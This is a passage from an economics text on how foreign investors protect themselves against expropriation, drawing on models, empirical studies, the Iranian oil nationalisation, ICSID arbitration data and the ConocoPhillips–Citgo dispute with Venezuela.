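Exports fell sharply, but the wells were already producing, and Mexican workers kept them going. The government sold oil to Germany and Italy until the Second World War closed those markets, and the country used more of it at home. In 1940 an American company, Sinclair, settled separately with Mexico. The United States wanted Mexico as an ally in the war, and in 1941 the two governments agreed to let experts value what the other American companies had lost. The experts settled on about $24 million in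 1942, a small part of what the companies had claimed. Shell's subsidiary settled in 1947 for about $81 million plus interest.

Mexico kept the industry and ran it through a state company, Pemex. The boycott hurt, and it may have helped the companies get some compensation, but it didn't reverse the expropriation. Several of the failures in the power plant example occurred together: the existing wells needed little new capital, other buyers appeared, and one of the companies broke with the others. Mexico's government had also decided that it didn't want foreign companies to develop its oil, so threatening to withhold their capital could have little effect.

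### Which investors leave

A single boycott can't show how investors usually react. Many studies instead compare a country's rating for expropriation risk with the investment it receives, and their results conflict. Akhtaruzzaman and colleagues, who found a large effect themselves, cite seven earlier studies in which secure contracts attracted investment and six with weak evidence or none. The results depended on the countries and years studied and on whether the study controlled for income. Ratings are also an indirect test, because they measure investors' fears rather than their response after a particular government breaks its word.

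Wellhausen tested the reaction more directly in the 2012 study, using 280 public arbitration claims that investors filed between 1998 and 2008. A claim shows other investors that a company believes the government did wrong, though it doesn't prove that the government did. The study covered yearly investment from each rich country into each emerging economy. In the year after a claim, investment from the claimant's country was on average $28.3 million lower than it would otherwise have been. The reduction was $46.8 million if there had been a claim in the previous five years. The average flow between two countries in the data was $83.2 million. Investment from other countries showed no significant change.

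A quarrel between two governments could cause both the broken contract and the fall in investment, and controlling for permanent features of each relationship doesn't rule that out. The effect on other investors from the claimant's country was also no longer statistically significant when Wellhausen controlled for trade agreements or military disputes, although those controls removed much of the data.

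Wellhausen's explanation is that companies from the same country share the same risks. They depend on the same investment treaty and diplomats, and a quarrel between their government and the host government can hurt all of them. A French company therefore learns more about its own prospects from a broken contract with another French company than from one with a Japanese company. Companies in the same industry don't have the same solidarity, because one may profit from another's loss.

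In Ukraine, for example, the government closed all gambling establishments in 2009 after a fire in a Russian-owned casino killed nine people. A day later almost half were reportedly open again. According to Wellhausen, Russian and Ukrainian owners were operating freely while the Estonian company Olympic, which had obeyed the order, kept its 24 casinos shut. After 27 days Olympic decided to sell up and estimated its losses at about $28 million.

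Argentina dealt with investors from several countries one at a time. By 2012 it was years late in paying about $300 million that tribunals had awarded to two American companies, and the United States suspended some of its trade benefits. Other countries' investors and governments did not publicly support the American action. Later that year Argentina nationalised YPF, its dominant energy company, which belonged to Repsol of Spain. Spain stopped importing Argentine biodiesel, a trade that had earned Argentine exporters about $1 billion the year before. The European Union passed only a non-binding resolution. Within months, Argentina and YPF were seeking new investors in Britain and other countries. In 2014 Repsol accepted $5 billion in Argentine government bonds, less than half of what it had demanded.

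In the power plant example, suppose the 3 a year from new projects now comes from companies of several nationalities, and only the plant owner's compatriots leave after a seizure. Their leaving deters the host only if they account for at least four-fifths of the new projects. If they account for a third, seizing the plant is worth 84 to the host, compared with 70 for keeping the deal.

### More investment and more nationalities

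If only a firm's compatriots react when a government breaks its contract, a government should find it easier to break contracts when its foreign investors come from many countries. Wellhausen tested this with an index of the effective number of nationalities among a country's investors, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each nationality's share. Four nationalities with a quarter each give an index of 4, but if one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the index is 1.9. The average in the data was 2.9, and the highest was 10.6, in Ukraine in 2003.

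In 52 countries between 1990 and 2008, one more effective nationality was associated with a rise of 0.115 in contract risk the following year, on the PRS Group's 12-point scale. Even a move from a single nationality to Ukraine's 10.6 would add only about 1.1 points on this measure, though Wellhausen calls the effects large. A Belgian export credit agency's prices for expropriation insurance also tended to be higher where there were more effective nationalities.

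By contrast, when a country's total stock of foreign investment grew, its contract risk tended to fall. Cole and English predicted this, but Thomas and Worrall's basic model implies the opposite.

The host's attitude to risk could account for the difference. A country with a lot of foreign capital is richer, so it may need the proceeds of a seizure less. This reduced need outweighs the larger amount it could seize only if the government's risk aversion, γ, is above 1, as with booms and slumps. In Thomas and Worrall's basic model, γ is zero.

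Wellhausen's figures can't confirm this explanation, since investors may put more money into countries where they already expect governments to keep their word. But if more investment does make contracts safer, each company that leaves a country makes the remaining companies a little less safe. A seizure that drives away investors of one nationality would then make another seizure more tempting, even if the remaining investors think the dispute has nothing to do with them.

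## How investors stay needed after the capital is sunk

An investor with no more capital to offer still has leverage if the asset earns less without the investor. The power plant in the earlier example earned 10 a year with the company and 6 without it. Even if no new projects were coming, the company could keep the plant by raising the host's share from 4 a year to 6.4. If the host could earn only 2 a year alone, a share of 2.8 would be enough. The company's protection comes from things the host can't seize along with the plant, such as managers, technical knowledge, spare parts or customers abroad.

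### When the managers leave

In Eaton and Gersovitz's single-period model, investors stay needed because a host that seizes their capital loses its foreign managers. Management here includes technical knowledge, organisation and access to overseas markets. The host cannot replace the managers with other foreigners, either because foreign managers boycott the country or because only the company's own people know how to run its equipment.

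In a simplified version of the copper mine example, an investment of *I* brings in receipts of 20√*I*. The efficient investment is 100, which leaves a net gain of 100. If many companies compete for the mine, the host can demand the whole net gain, 20√*I* − *I*. But if the host could get three-quarters of the receipts without the company's managers, it would prefer to seize the mine once the investment exceeded 25, because three-quarters of the receipts would then be more than the net gain. So nobody invests more than 25, and the host gets 75 instead of 100. A host that could get only half of the receipts alone would attract the full investment of 100 and receive the whole net gain of 100.

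A heavier penalty for seizure makes the host better off if investors compete, but worse off if there is only one investor. A single investor pays the host only as much as the host could gain by seizing the investment, so a heavier penalty lets the investor pay less.

In the model, countries with many skilled managers and little capital stay short of foreign capital. Training more managers can even lower national income, because it makes seizure more attractive and so keeps investors away. If they can't tell how many capable managers a country will have, some investors will guess wrong and lose their property.

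A company can also be useful to a government because it bears risk. A government that seizes a plantation takes on the risk of a bad harvest. If it dislikes risk more than the foreign shareholders do, it may be less likely to seize a riskier project.

### A host that can run the project less well

The economist Marcus Opp combined the skill gap with a relationship that continues indefinitely. His paper circulated as *Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp, 2008) and appeared in a journal four years later as Opp (2012). In his model, the government can run the project alone but makes only a fraction *ρ* of the highest yearly profit, *π*, that the company could make. If the company invests *I* and produces *Y*, the government can be trusted only if

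(*Y* − *I*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *Y* + δ*ρπ*/(1 − δ).

The left side is the government's income if the company hands over its entire profit every year. The right side is the government's income if it seizes one year's output and then runs the project itself. If no investment satisfies this condition, no foreign company will invest.

Suppose capital wears out within a year and yearly output is 20√*I*, so *π* is 100. The condition can then hold only if *ρ* is at most δ. The table shows the yearly results once the relationship has settled, using discount factors of 0.75 for the government and 0.85 for the company, taken from one of Opp's illustrations.

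| Profit the government could make alone | Company invests | Government gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 44 | 55 |
| 50 | 78 | 82 | 17 |
| 72 | 78 | 98 | 0.5 |
| 75 | 56 | 94 | 0 |
| 76 | 0 | 76 | 0 |

As the government's skill rises to 72, more of the money goes to the government and less to the company, while investment stays the same. Between 72 and 75, the company earns nothing and has to invest less to deter expropriation. Above 75, foreign investment ends, and the government has only its own, less productive operation. Its skill would have to rise almost to the company's level before its income returned to what it was at 72.

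Opp also predicts which businesses a government will seize first. A new regime or a shortage of cash can make a government suddenly less patient. With the formulas above, a sector where the government could make 70 per cent of the company's profit becomes unprotected once δ falls below 0.7, while a sector where it could make 30 per cent can remain safe until δ falls below 0.3. Low-technology sectors should therefore be seized first, and Opp points out that mining, oil and utilities were riskier than manufacturing and trade in Kobrin's data. But mines and power grids are also harder to move than most factories, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the risk is due to technology and how much to sunk capital.

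His example from Bolivia is also ambiguous. He writes that the government had to abandon its announced takeover of the gas industry in 2006 because it lacked local experts. Hajzler counts the same episode as a takeover, so the lack of experts may have limited what the state took without preventing the seizure.

Contracts also provide some evidence. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (2013) examined how much oil and gas tax terms shield host countries from swings in the oil price. Countries with more production expertise got less of this insurance. Such insurance lets the company keep more of the profit in a boom, which is when a government that can run the wells itself is most tempted to seize them.

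### Spreading production across countries

If a factory makes gearboxes for one company's cars and the cars are assembled abroad, it is of little use to a government that seizes it, because the former owner was its only customer. Thomas and Worrall list splitting an activity between countries as one way companies try to prevent expropriation. Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, found that the foreign-owned share of a subsidiary appeared to depend on how much of its output went to other parts of the same company, as well as on the company's technology and how distinctive its products were.

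This protection adds shipping costs and tariffs, and the company may lose the savings from making everything in one place. It also makes the company more vulnerable to each host, since a government that cuts off the supply of gearboxes can stop the assembly line abroad. Making every part in two countries would solve that problem but require more factories.

Links of this kind may also help investors in disputes over regulation. A state that loses an investment arbitration must pay compensation but can keep the disputed rule. Still, Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2020) found in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* that states cancelled about 24 per cent of the regulations investors had challenged. They argue that companies whose local business is deeply integrated into international production have outsized influence over such decisions.

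### Keeping know-how, parts and customers outside

A company can make its plant hard to run without help from headquarters. It might design equipment that needs the company's spare parts, keep the formula for a chemical at home, or sell the product under a trademark that the host can't use. Schnitzer's model, as Christensen summarises it, shows that control over one essential input can protect the whole investment. If that control is too weak, the company still invests less than the efficient amount.

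The need to stay useful to the host can lead a company to choose worse technology. Suppose a standard plant earns 20 a year, and the host could earn 15 by running it without the company. A specialised plant earns only 18, but the host could earn just 6 from it without the company. If a single company pays the host what the host could earn without it, the company keeps 5 from the standard plant and 12 from the specialised one. It will therefore choose the specialised plant, although total earnings fall by 2 and the host's income falls by 9. Eaton and Gersovitz show that the host can gain from such distortions when investors compete, because investing is safer when a plant is harder to use after a seizure.

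Investors in mines and oil wells have less to withhold from a host government. Christensen argues that most developing countries should be able to run a mine once its routines are in place. Minerals and oil also need no trademark, so a government can sell copper from a seized mine at about the same price as the previous owner could.

Secrecy can conflict with other ways of staying on good terms with the host. *An Integrated Approach to International Energy Investment Protection* (James and McKnight, 2026) includes technology and training among the benefits that can encourage a host to cooperate. But training weakens the company's own protection unless the company keeps developing something new.

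### Building in stages

A company can also hold back part of the project. Moran, cited by Thomas and Worrall, found that corporate planners in chemicals and petrochemicals departed from the best engineering and economic design by dividing investments into a series, so that they would have "something new to offer when host authorities pressed in". Imperial Oil's six stages at Cold Lake had a similar effect.

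Building a mine in stages reduces the company's gain. The copper mine costs 100 and brings in 200 if the company builds it all at once. If the company instead builds it in four equal parts, a year apart, and each part brings in its share of the receipts, the net gain falls from 100 to about 89 at 8 per cent interest. If building in parts also raises construction costs by a tenth, the net gain falls to about 80. In return, the company risks only about a quarter of its capital in the first year.

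Staged investment protects the investor less as the project nears completion, because after the last stage the investor has nothing left to withhold. If everyone knows which stage is the last, the protection can fail at earlier stages too, by backward induction. Staging works best where the end is uncertain, or where an old plant will need a new process.

Oil companies slowed down when their property became less secure. In *I'll Pay You Later*, Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2023) use 1967 as a turning point. Major powers began to intervene less with their armed forces then, so investors could rely less on outside enforcement. After 1967, oil and gas investment, production and taxation were delayed, by up to five years at first. The delay disappeared as relations between companies and governments matured, which fits Thomas and Worrall's model of investment that starts slowly and grows.

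Oil companies have trouble investing in stages because the risky exploration comes first. Once a company finds oil, it has little left to offer the government if it is good only at exploration. Opp argues that this gives companies a reason to combine exploration with extraction. If a company can also extract oil better than the government could, it can later earn enough to cover the cost of exploration, including dry wells.

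### Spare capacity elsewhere

A company can also protect itself by deliberately building more capacity than it needs, a strategy the economist Eckhard Janeba analysed in 2000. Suppose one factory can supply the company's whole market. It earns 30 a year after running costs, and its capital costs 10 a year. Once the factory is built, the government can tax away up to 30. If the company builds a second, identical factory in another country, it can move all production to whichever country taxes it less. Competition between the two governments then pushes the tax down towards zero.

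The second factory costs another 10 a year and adds nothing to total output. The company's yearly gain is about 10, compared with 20 if it could have trusted the first government not to tax it. That is still much better than losing the whole 30 in tax.

The threat fails if the two governments agree on a common tax, or if demand grows until the company needs both factories. It gives less protection against outright seizure, because the first government could keep the seized factory running if it found customers. It is of little use to a mining company, which can't duplicate a rich deposit.

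### Partners and suppliers who would lose too

Local firms may defend a foreign company if they depend on its business. *Under One Roof* (Johns and Wellhausen 2016) models a single decision by a government under political pressure to break its contract with such a company. The company and its partners can offer the government benefits that depend on how it treats the company, such as tax revenue, political donations, bribes or spending on schools and clinics. The government breaks the contract if the value it can extract from the company, plus the political benefit, exceeds what the company and its partners offer together.

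Suppose the government could extract 40 from the company, and the company and its suppliers offer the government benefits worth 60 for honouring its contract. The government will honour the contract unless breaking it brings a political benefit of more than 20. The firms don't know how large that benefit is, so they sometimes offer too little and the government seizes the company. Stronger links make the suppliers willing to offer more. A government that learns to run the business can extract more than 40, which makes the company less safe.

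Dividing the same purchases among more suppliers weakens a company's protection against expropriation. A supplier that sells the company $1 million of goods has a strong reason to defend it. Two suppliers that sell it $500,000 each will each be tempted to leave the lobbying to the other.

Johns and Wellhausen first tested this with 94 arbitration claims that American companies brought against 38 countries between 2002 and 2012. Countries that had more supply-chain trade with the United States faced fewer claims relative to the amount of American investment in them. The connection was weak, reaching only the 10 per cent level of statistical significance in three of four tests. They treat this analysis as a check on whether the idea is plausible.

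They then surveyed American companies operating in Russia. They contacted 703 people, and 56 replied. The table gives the average concern about the government lowering the value of an investment or transferring its ownership, now or in the next five years, on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important).

| Share of supplies bought from Russian firms | Companies | Average concern |
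|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1.8 |
| 1–24% | 7 | 3.1 |
| 25–49% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 50–74% | 9 | 2.1 |
| 75% or more | 23 | 2.0 |

After controlling for industry, size and other features, companies that bought 1–24 per cent of their supplies in Russia scored about 1.6 points higher than those that bought at least 75 per cent there. The companies with no Russian suppliers don't fit the pattern, but some may have had no suppliers at all. The groups are very small, and 39 of the 56 respondents worked in services, including 12 in law. Companies that already felt safe may also have chosen to buy more locally.

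Companies in foreign-dominated industries worried less, which fits the model if the state has little experience in those industries. The size of a company's investment made no clear difference, although the model predicts that larger companies are safer because their partners have more to lose.

In Azerbaijan, Johns and Wellhausen compared BP, which led oil and gas drilling in the Caspian Sea, with Barmek, a Turkish company that won a 25-year contract in 2001 to run the electricity grid of Baku, the capital. Business people there said BP's many suppliers gave it a *krisha*, or "roof", a word that in the former Soviet Union usually means a protection racket. Barmek relied instead on personal contacts, above all the minister of economic development, whom the authorities arrested in October 2005 on charges of plotting a coup. By 2006 prosecutors had brought 30 criminal cases against Barmek's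 employees, and the government eventually forced a change to Azerbaijani ownership. The power stations that supplied Barmek had little reason to intervene, because whoever ran the grid would still need their electricity. But BP was also in joint ventures with the state oil company, so its suppliers may not have been the main reason it was safe.

A local shareholder can also help protect a foreign investor from expropriation, in return for a share of the profit. In a model by Konrad and Lommerud that Christensen describes, the foreign parent company moves some profit abroad through the prices at which it trades with its own subsidiary. The government can't tell how much, and local shareholders also make seizure less attractive to it. Andersson found that about three-quarters of expropriations involved wholly owned subsidiaries, which also suggests that local shareholders offer protection,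 though the figure may partly reflect how common such subsidiaries were. In the Russian survey, having a joint venture made no reliable difference.

### Does the bargain obsolesce in manufacturing?

Manufacturers can use most of these devices more easily than mining companies can, so they should keep more bargaining power. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. The results were consistent with the idea that each side's bargaining power determines the terms. But manufacturing did not show the built-in shift of power towards the host country that researchers had found in mining and oil.

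Bennett and Sharpe found that foreign carmakers in Mexico gained power as local businesses came to depend on them. Johns and Wellhausen's model could explain this, because each new supplier that depends on a company's orders is another firm with a reason to defend it.

Thomas and Worrall nevertheless expect the host's share of the profit to rise in manufacturing too. In their model the postponed payments keep the factory safe, so a company could hand over a growing share of the profit while becoming less likely to lose its property. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to measure, since a study of ownership or security could find no obsolescence in such a case even though the company's expected profit was falling.

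In Opp's model, the host government's share can also fall. If several carmakers compete to enter a large market, the government may get very good terms at the start, including money up front. It is less patient than the company, so it values early payments highly, and the company in effect lends it money. The company can expect repayment because the government still needs its technology. The government's share then declines to its long-run level. The bargain can therefore move towards either side, depending on how favourable the first terms were to the government.

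### When the host learns

All these devices stop protecting the investor once the host can copy the withheld input, buy it elsewhere or manage without it. Chile learned to run its copper mines from staff the American companies had trained. Venezuela learned to run its oil industry but later lost much of that ability.

Foreign companies controlled Venezuela's oil operations until 1976, when the government nationalised the industry and created a state company, PDVSA, to explore, produce, refine and export. According to James and McKnight, PDVSA worked with considerable independence in the 1980s and 1990s and brought in a disproportionate share of the country's revenue. It still formed partnerships with international companies, so it had not replaced all of their expertise, but it could keep the industry going without them.

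Strikes hit PDVSA in the early 2000s. President Hugo Chávez's government reorganised the company, and tens of thousands of highly skilled workers left, many of them blacklisted. In 2006 the government required PDVSA to hold at least 60 per cent of every crude oil project, and foreign partners had to accept new terms or leave. Opp cites a study from the same year that put the productivity gap between PDVSA and private companies at up to 50 per cent. His model implies that a wider gap should have made foreign companies safer, but high oil prices had also raised the gain from taking their projects.

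Venezuela's oil industry deteriorated over the next decade, and production fell further after the United States imposed sanctions in 2017 and 2019. In early 2026, after the United States removed President Nicolás Maduro from power, Venezuela amended its oil law to make foreign investment easier.

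## Treaties, arbitration and force as outside enforcement

An outside party, such as the investor's home government or a foreign court, can punish a host country even when the investor has nothing left that the host needs. Venezuela changed its oil law after the United States used force, and no oil company could have achieved that change by withholding managers or spare parts.

In the power plant example, the host gains 24 by seizing the plant once the new projects have ended, so an outside penalty protects the company if it costs the host at least that much. The company loses 60 from a seizure, so an order to pay full compensation at once would be enough even if the host had only a 40 per cent chance of having to pay. If the host expects to pay only after ten years, with 5 per cent interest, the chance has to be about 70 per cent, because a host with a δ of 0.9 discounts the future at 11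 per cent a year.

### Force and aid sanctions

In 1951 Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government held a majority of the shares. The company's refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. Britain sent warships but decided against landing troops, partly because the United States objected. The company threatened to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil, and the other big oil companies, which controlled most of the world's tankers, avoided it. They replaced the lost supply with oil from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and Iran's exports almost stopped.

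This boycott held together much better than the one against Mexico in 1938, yet Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, didn't give the industry back. In August 1953 the American and British secret services helped to overthrow him. The next government signed an agreement in 1954 with a group of foreign companies, which would run the industry and share the profits equally with Iran. The old owner, now called British Petroleum, got 40 per cent of the group. American companies, which had owned none of the seized property, got another 40 per cent. Britain had needed American help, and its company lost its monopoly despite the coup's success.

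In 1962 the United States Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that seized American property and did not take appropriate steps towards compensation within six months. In its first ten years the United States formally applied it only once, against Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. Ceylon had taken over petrol stations and other property of the American companies Esso and Caltex in 1962, and the United States suspended aid in February 1963. Ceylon's government then extended its state oil corporation's monopoly to all importing and selling of petroleum, and the companies lost what they had left. They got a settlement in 1965, after an election had brought in a new government.

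One weakness was that the penalty didn't grow with the size of the seizure. Suppose the host has two power plants like the one in the example, and loses aid worth 30 if it takes either or both. Seizing one plant gains it 24, less than the aid is worth, but seizing both gains it 48. Once the aid has gone, a government that took only one plant can take the other without further penalty. Ceylon was in roughly that position in 1963. The ultimatum had also turned a quarrel over the price of petrol stations into one about national independence, so the government would have lost votes by backing down.

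Suspending aid also hurt the United States, because it gave aid to gain influence. When Peru seized an American oil company's property in 1968, President Nixon's administration found reasons not to apply the amendment, and in 1973 Congress allowed presidents to waive it. By then the use of force had also become less likely.

### From a treaty to a seized asset

An investment treaty lets the company seek a penalty without waiting for its home government to act. Each state that signs agrees in advance to arbitrate claims by investors from the other. After a seizure, the company can accept that offer by filing a claim, and the host can't then withdraw its consent. Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Honduras left ICSID in 2024 and rejoined in July 2026 as its 159th member state. In the year to June 2026, the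 centre administered a record 363 cases, and 83 proceedings ended, according to ICSID (2026).

By then ICSID had registered 1,118 cases since its foundation, including 60 in the latest year. HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that 62 per cent of the new cases relied on treaties between two states and only 8 per cent on a contract with the host state. Oil, gas and mining accounted for 43 per cent.

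A tribunal, usually of three arbitrators, decides whether the host broke the treaty. If it did, the tribunal normally orders compensation and rarely orders the return of the property. The loser can't appeal on the substance. It can ask a separate committee to annul an ICSID award, but only for serious defects such as corruption of an arbitrator or a failure to give reasons.

If the host still doesn't pay, the investor has to find the host's property in other countries. Courts in ICSID's member states must treat an award like a final judgment of their own, and the law firm Linklaters notes that the ICSID Convention gives them no ground for refusing. But the legal website International Arbitration explains that national law, including its rules on sovereign immunity, governs the seizure of assets. Those rules generally protect embassies, warships and central bank reserves, but not commercial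 property. A state-owned company's property usually counts as the company's own, so a creditor of the state can't take it without showing that the company and the state are in effect one.

Many disputes end in a new deal instead of a payment. An award gives the investor something to bargain with, much as new capital did before. Strain, Lie and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance politics and international investment disputes*, follow the Spanish company Unión Fenosa Gas, which won $2.01 billion from Egypt in 2018 because Egypt had stopped supplying the company's gas plant. Egypt applied for annulment, and the company began enforcement proceedings in the United States, Britain and three other jurisdictions. In 2021 the parties completed a settlement that restarted the plant and reorganised its ownership, without any direct payment from Egypt. Pakistan replaced an $845 million award to the Turkish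 company Karkey with terms that included releasing its detained ships.

### How often investors win, and how often states pay

Of the ICSID arbitrations that ended in the year to June 2026, 37 per cent were settled or otherwise discontinued. Tribunals decided the rest, and in 70 per cent of those the investor got no damages. The average for decided cases over ICSID's history is 55 per cent, and HSF Kramer warn that a single year has too few cases to establish a trend. Investors who won usually got much less than they had claimed, and only three of the eleven awards that allow a comparison granted more than half of the claim. These figures don't measure an expropriated company's chances very well, because many claims concern milder measures, and a government facing a strong claim may settle before the tribunal rules.

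No public register records whether states pay arbitration awards to investors. *Compliance with ISDS Awards* (Chernykh, Langford and colleagues, 2022) compares two searches of databases, court papers and press reports. In the earlier search, Gaillard and Penusliski examined 170 awards against the 32 most-sued states. They found that states had paid 85 and that annulment requests were pending for 34, but they couldn't tell whether the other 51 had been paid. Chernykh and colleagues examined 46 awards against 30 states that investors had rarely sued. States had paid or kept to a later settlement in 15 cases and had not in 7, and the other 24 were unknown. Only three states had complied without either side starting further proceedings.

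ICSID's own study, published in 2024, found a much higher rate of voluntary compliance, 90 per cent according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But this figure excludes awards with unknown outcomes and those where enforcement was pending or the investor hadn't pursued it. Excluding the pending and unknown cases would raise Gaillard and Penusliski's rate from 50 to 100 per cent. In the sample of rarely sued states, excluding the unknown cases alone would raise the rate from 33 to 68 per cent. Some of the awards with unknown outcomes have probably been paid, since an investor that has its money has less reason to talk to the press than one still waiting for it.

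States may pay awards mainly for reasons other than the threat of losing assets. Argentina resisted five awards from 2005–08 but eventually paid part of what it owed. In a study that Chernykh and colleagues summarise, Daniel Peat found that enforcement through foreign courts hardly affected its decision. Opinion in congress and among the public mattered more, as did access to bond markets, development bank loans and American trade preferences. A country that didn't need this financing or these trade preferences would presumably have found it easier to refuse to pay.

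### ConocoPhillips and Citgo

The American company ConocoPhillips has pursued Venezuela through nearly every stage of this process. In the 1990s it invested in two projects to produce and upgrade the very heavy oil of the Orinoco Belt, and in an offshore field. As the oil price rose, the government raised royalties and taxes. In 2007 President Chávez required PDVSA to hold at least 60 per cent of these projects. Chevron, BP, Total and Statoil accepted. ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil refused, and the government took over their interests in June.

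ConocoPhillips filed a claim at ICSID that year through Dutch subsidiaries, because Venezuela had an investment treaty with the Netherlands and none with the United States. In 2013 the tribunal found that Venezuela had failed to negotiate in good faith over compensation. In March 2019 it awarded about $8.7 billion, plus interest. Venezuela had left ICSID in 2012, but that didn't affect a claim already under way. Venezuela applied to have the award annulled, and a committee rejected the application in January 2025.

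ConocoPhillips at first had more success collecting a smaller award. In April 2018 another tribunal ordered PDVSA to pay the company about $2 billion under the original contracts. Courts in the Dutch Caribbean let ConocoPhillips seize oil and terminals that PDVSA needed for its exports. Within four months PDVSA agreed to pay in instalments, but it stopped after paying about $750 million.

The biggest Venezuelan asset within creditors' reach was Citgo, an American refiner that PDVSA owned through a Delaware company, PDV Holding. In 2018 the Canadian mining company Crystallex, which had won an award over a gold project, persuaded a federal court in Delaware that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so completely that the two should be treated as one. Crystallex could then seek the shares in PDV Holding to collect its award. Other creditors, including ConocoPhillips, joined the case. Together they were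 pursuing about $19 billion, according to The Maritime Executive's *Court Paves Way for Sale of Venezuelan-Owned Refiner Citgo*.

In November 2025 Judge Leonard Stark approved the sale of PDV Holding, Citgo's parent, for $5.9 billion to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott. The court's adviser had valued Citgo at about $13 billion, and Venezuela put it above $18 billion, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *US Judge Approves $5.9 Billion Elliott Bid for Citgo Parent PDV Holding*. By either estimate, Venezuela would lose an asset worth at least twice what its creditors would get for it. The proceeds would cover less than a third of the claims, and the court pays creditors in order of priority. ConocoPhillips's contract award is near the front of the queue, and its much larger treaty award is further back.

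In January 2026 Amber looked ready to complete the purchase (Blum, 2026, *Paul Singer's Elliott positioned to win Venezuela's forced sale of Citgo Petroleum*), but the sale was still in dispute at the beginning of December. Venezuela had appealed, arguing that the process had an appearance of bias, though the appeal judges seemed sceptical at a hearing in October (Law360, *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*). PDVSA was also preparing to appoint new boards for PDV Holding and Citgo while it tried to stop the sale (CiudadCCS, *Pdvsa prevé nombrar nuevas juntas directivas para sus filiales en EEUU*). On 1 December the mining company Gold Reserve, a creditor and rival bidder, was asking the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the auction, citing Citgo's recovery and a bid of $12.13 billion (Mann, 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*).

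Holders of PDVSA bonds that fell due in 2020 have a competing claim, because PDVSA had pledged just over half the shares in Citgo Holding, Citgo's immediate parent, as security. A US appeals court upheld the bonds in October 2026 (Padilla, 2026, *Tribunal de EEUU confirma validez de los Bonos PDVSA 2020*), but the US Treasury had barred the bondholders from seizing the shares until 18 December (Farnetano, 2026, *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*). The auction's winner also needs the Treasury's permission, and in January the appeals court had asked the Trump administration whether Maduro's capture affected the case, Argus Media reports. The American government can still decide whether and when this penalty takes effect, even though investment treaties were meant to keep such disputes out of diplomacy.

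Nineteen years had passed since the takeover. If the host in the power plant example expected to pay the full 60 after nineteen years, the payment would cost it only about 20 in today's terms at 5 per cent interest. That is less than the 24 needed to deter it, even if payment were certain. Oil prices were also high in 2007, and Venezuela's government could expect a successor to be in office when payment came due.

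### The dispute over treaties

Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that treaties have made Vernon's model out of date. Governments could once renegotiate easily if a deposit proved unexpectedly rich, the price soared or the first terms were too generous, but now a company can respond with a treaty claim. Governments therefore have to get the first contract right and include terms that cover possible changes in circumstances.

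Their advice is sound for price changes. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal point to research showing that a contract can avoid some hold-ups by setting out in advance how its terms will change after a specified event, such as a price rise. But in Vernon's account, the government is weakest when it signs the first contract. Simmons (2014), in *Bargaining over BITs, Arbitrating Awards*, found that developing countries in a weak bargaining position are more likely to sign investment treaties, and to accept ones that restrict their later freedom more.

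Vernon's model still explains some disputes. Mali forced new terms on Barrick's gold mine even though Barrick had filed a claim at ICSID, and Barrick dropped the claim as part of the settlement in 2025. A treaty makes reopening a contract more expensive, by an amount that depends on the odds and delays described above.

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued in 1997 that poor countries sign away their power to renegotiate because they compete for the same investors, so each gains by signing even though all would be better off if none did. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal show that countries can fall into this trap even if none would gain by being the only one to sign. In their example of ten countries, a country that signs gets a payoff of 9, whatever the others do. One that doesn't sign gets a payoff equal to the number of non-signers, because every country that signs draws investment away from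 the rest.

| Countries that have signed | Each signer gets | Each non-signer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | – |

If nobody has signed, a country that signs alone drops from 10 to 9, so all ten can stay out indefinitely. But if any two sign, each of the others gets 8 by staying out and 9 by joining. All ten end up signing, and each is worse off than at the start. The first two might sign because their leaders benefit personally, or because rich countries offer them aid or weapons.

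The example shows only that this can happen, not that it did. The loss follows from the assumption that ten signatures leave each country with 9. If treaties persuade companies to build projects they would otherwise abandon, the figure could be above 10. In Grout's hold-up model, a binding contract benefits a host that could otherwise extract most of the gain and leaves a weaker host worse off. So a treaty might help the governments that investors fear most and hurt the others.

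It is hard to establish whether treaties bring in more investment, partly because countries often sign them while opening up to foreign companies in other ways. Some studies find a clear increase and others find none. Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki pooled dozens of studies in 2021 and concluded that the average effect was close to zero. Allee and Peinhardt, quoted by Chernykh and colleagues, found that the benefits depend on a government honouring its treaties and staying out of arbitration. The average could therefore hide differences between governments.

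Countries with rich deposits have the least reason to sign investment treaties. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal note that many poor countries offer cheap labour but few have large reserves of oil or copper, so mining and oil companies accept terms that a clothing manufacturer would refuse. Western oil companies, for example, invested in Russia despite an above-average risk of expropriation. Yet mining and oil investors need protection more than others do once they have built, and they bring the most claims.

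Some governments have tried to rewrite the treaties instead of leaving them. Newer treaties spell out the state's right to regulate and exempt certain policies, but they often lead to the same results in practice, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *New Treaties, Old Outcomes* (2026). Chaisse (2025), in *Fixing the asymmetry*, notes that contracts often lack a clause letting the government start arbitration against the company.

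### Courts and property outside the host's control

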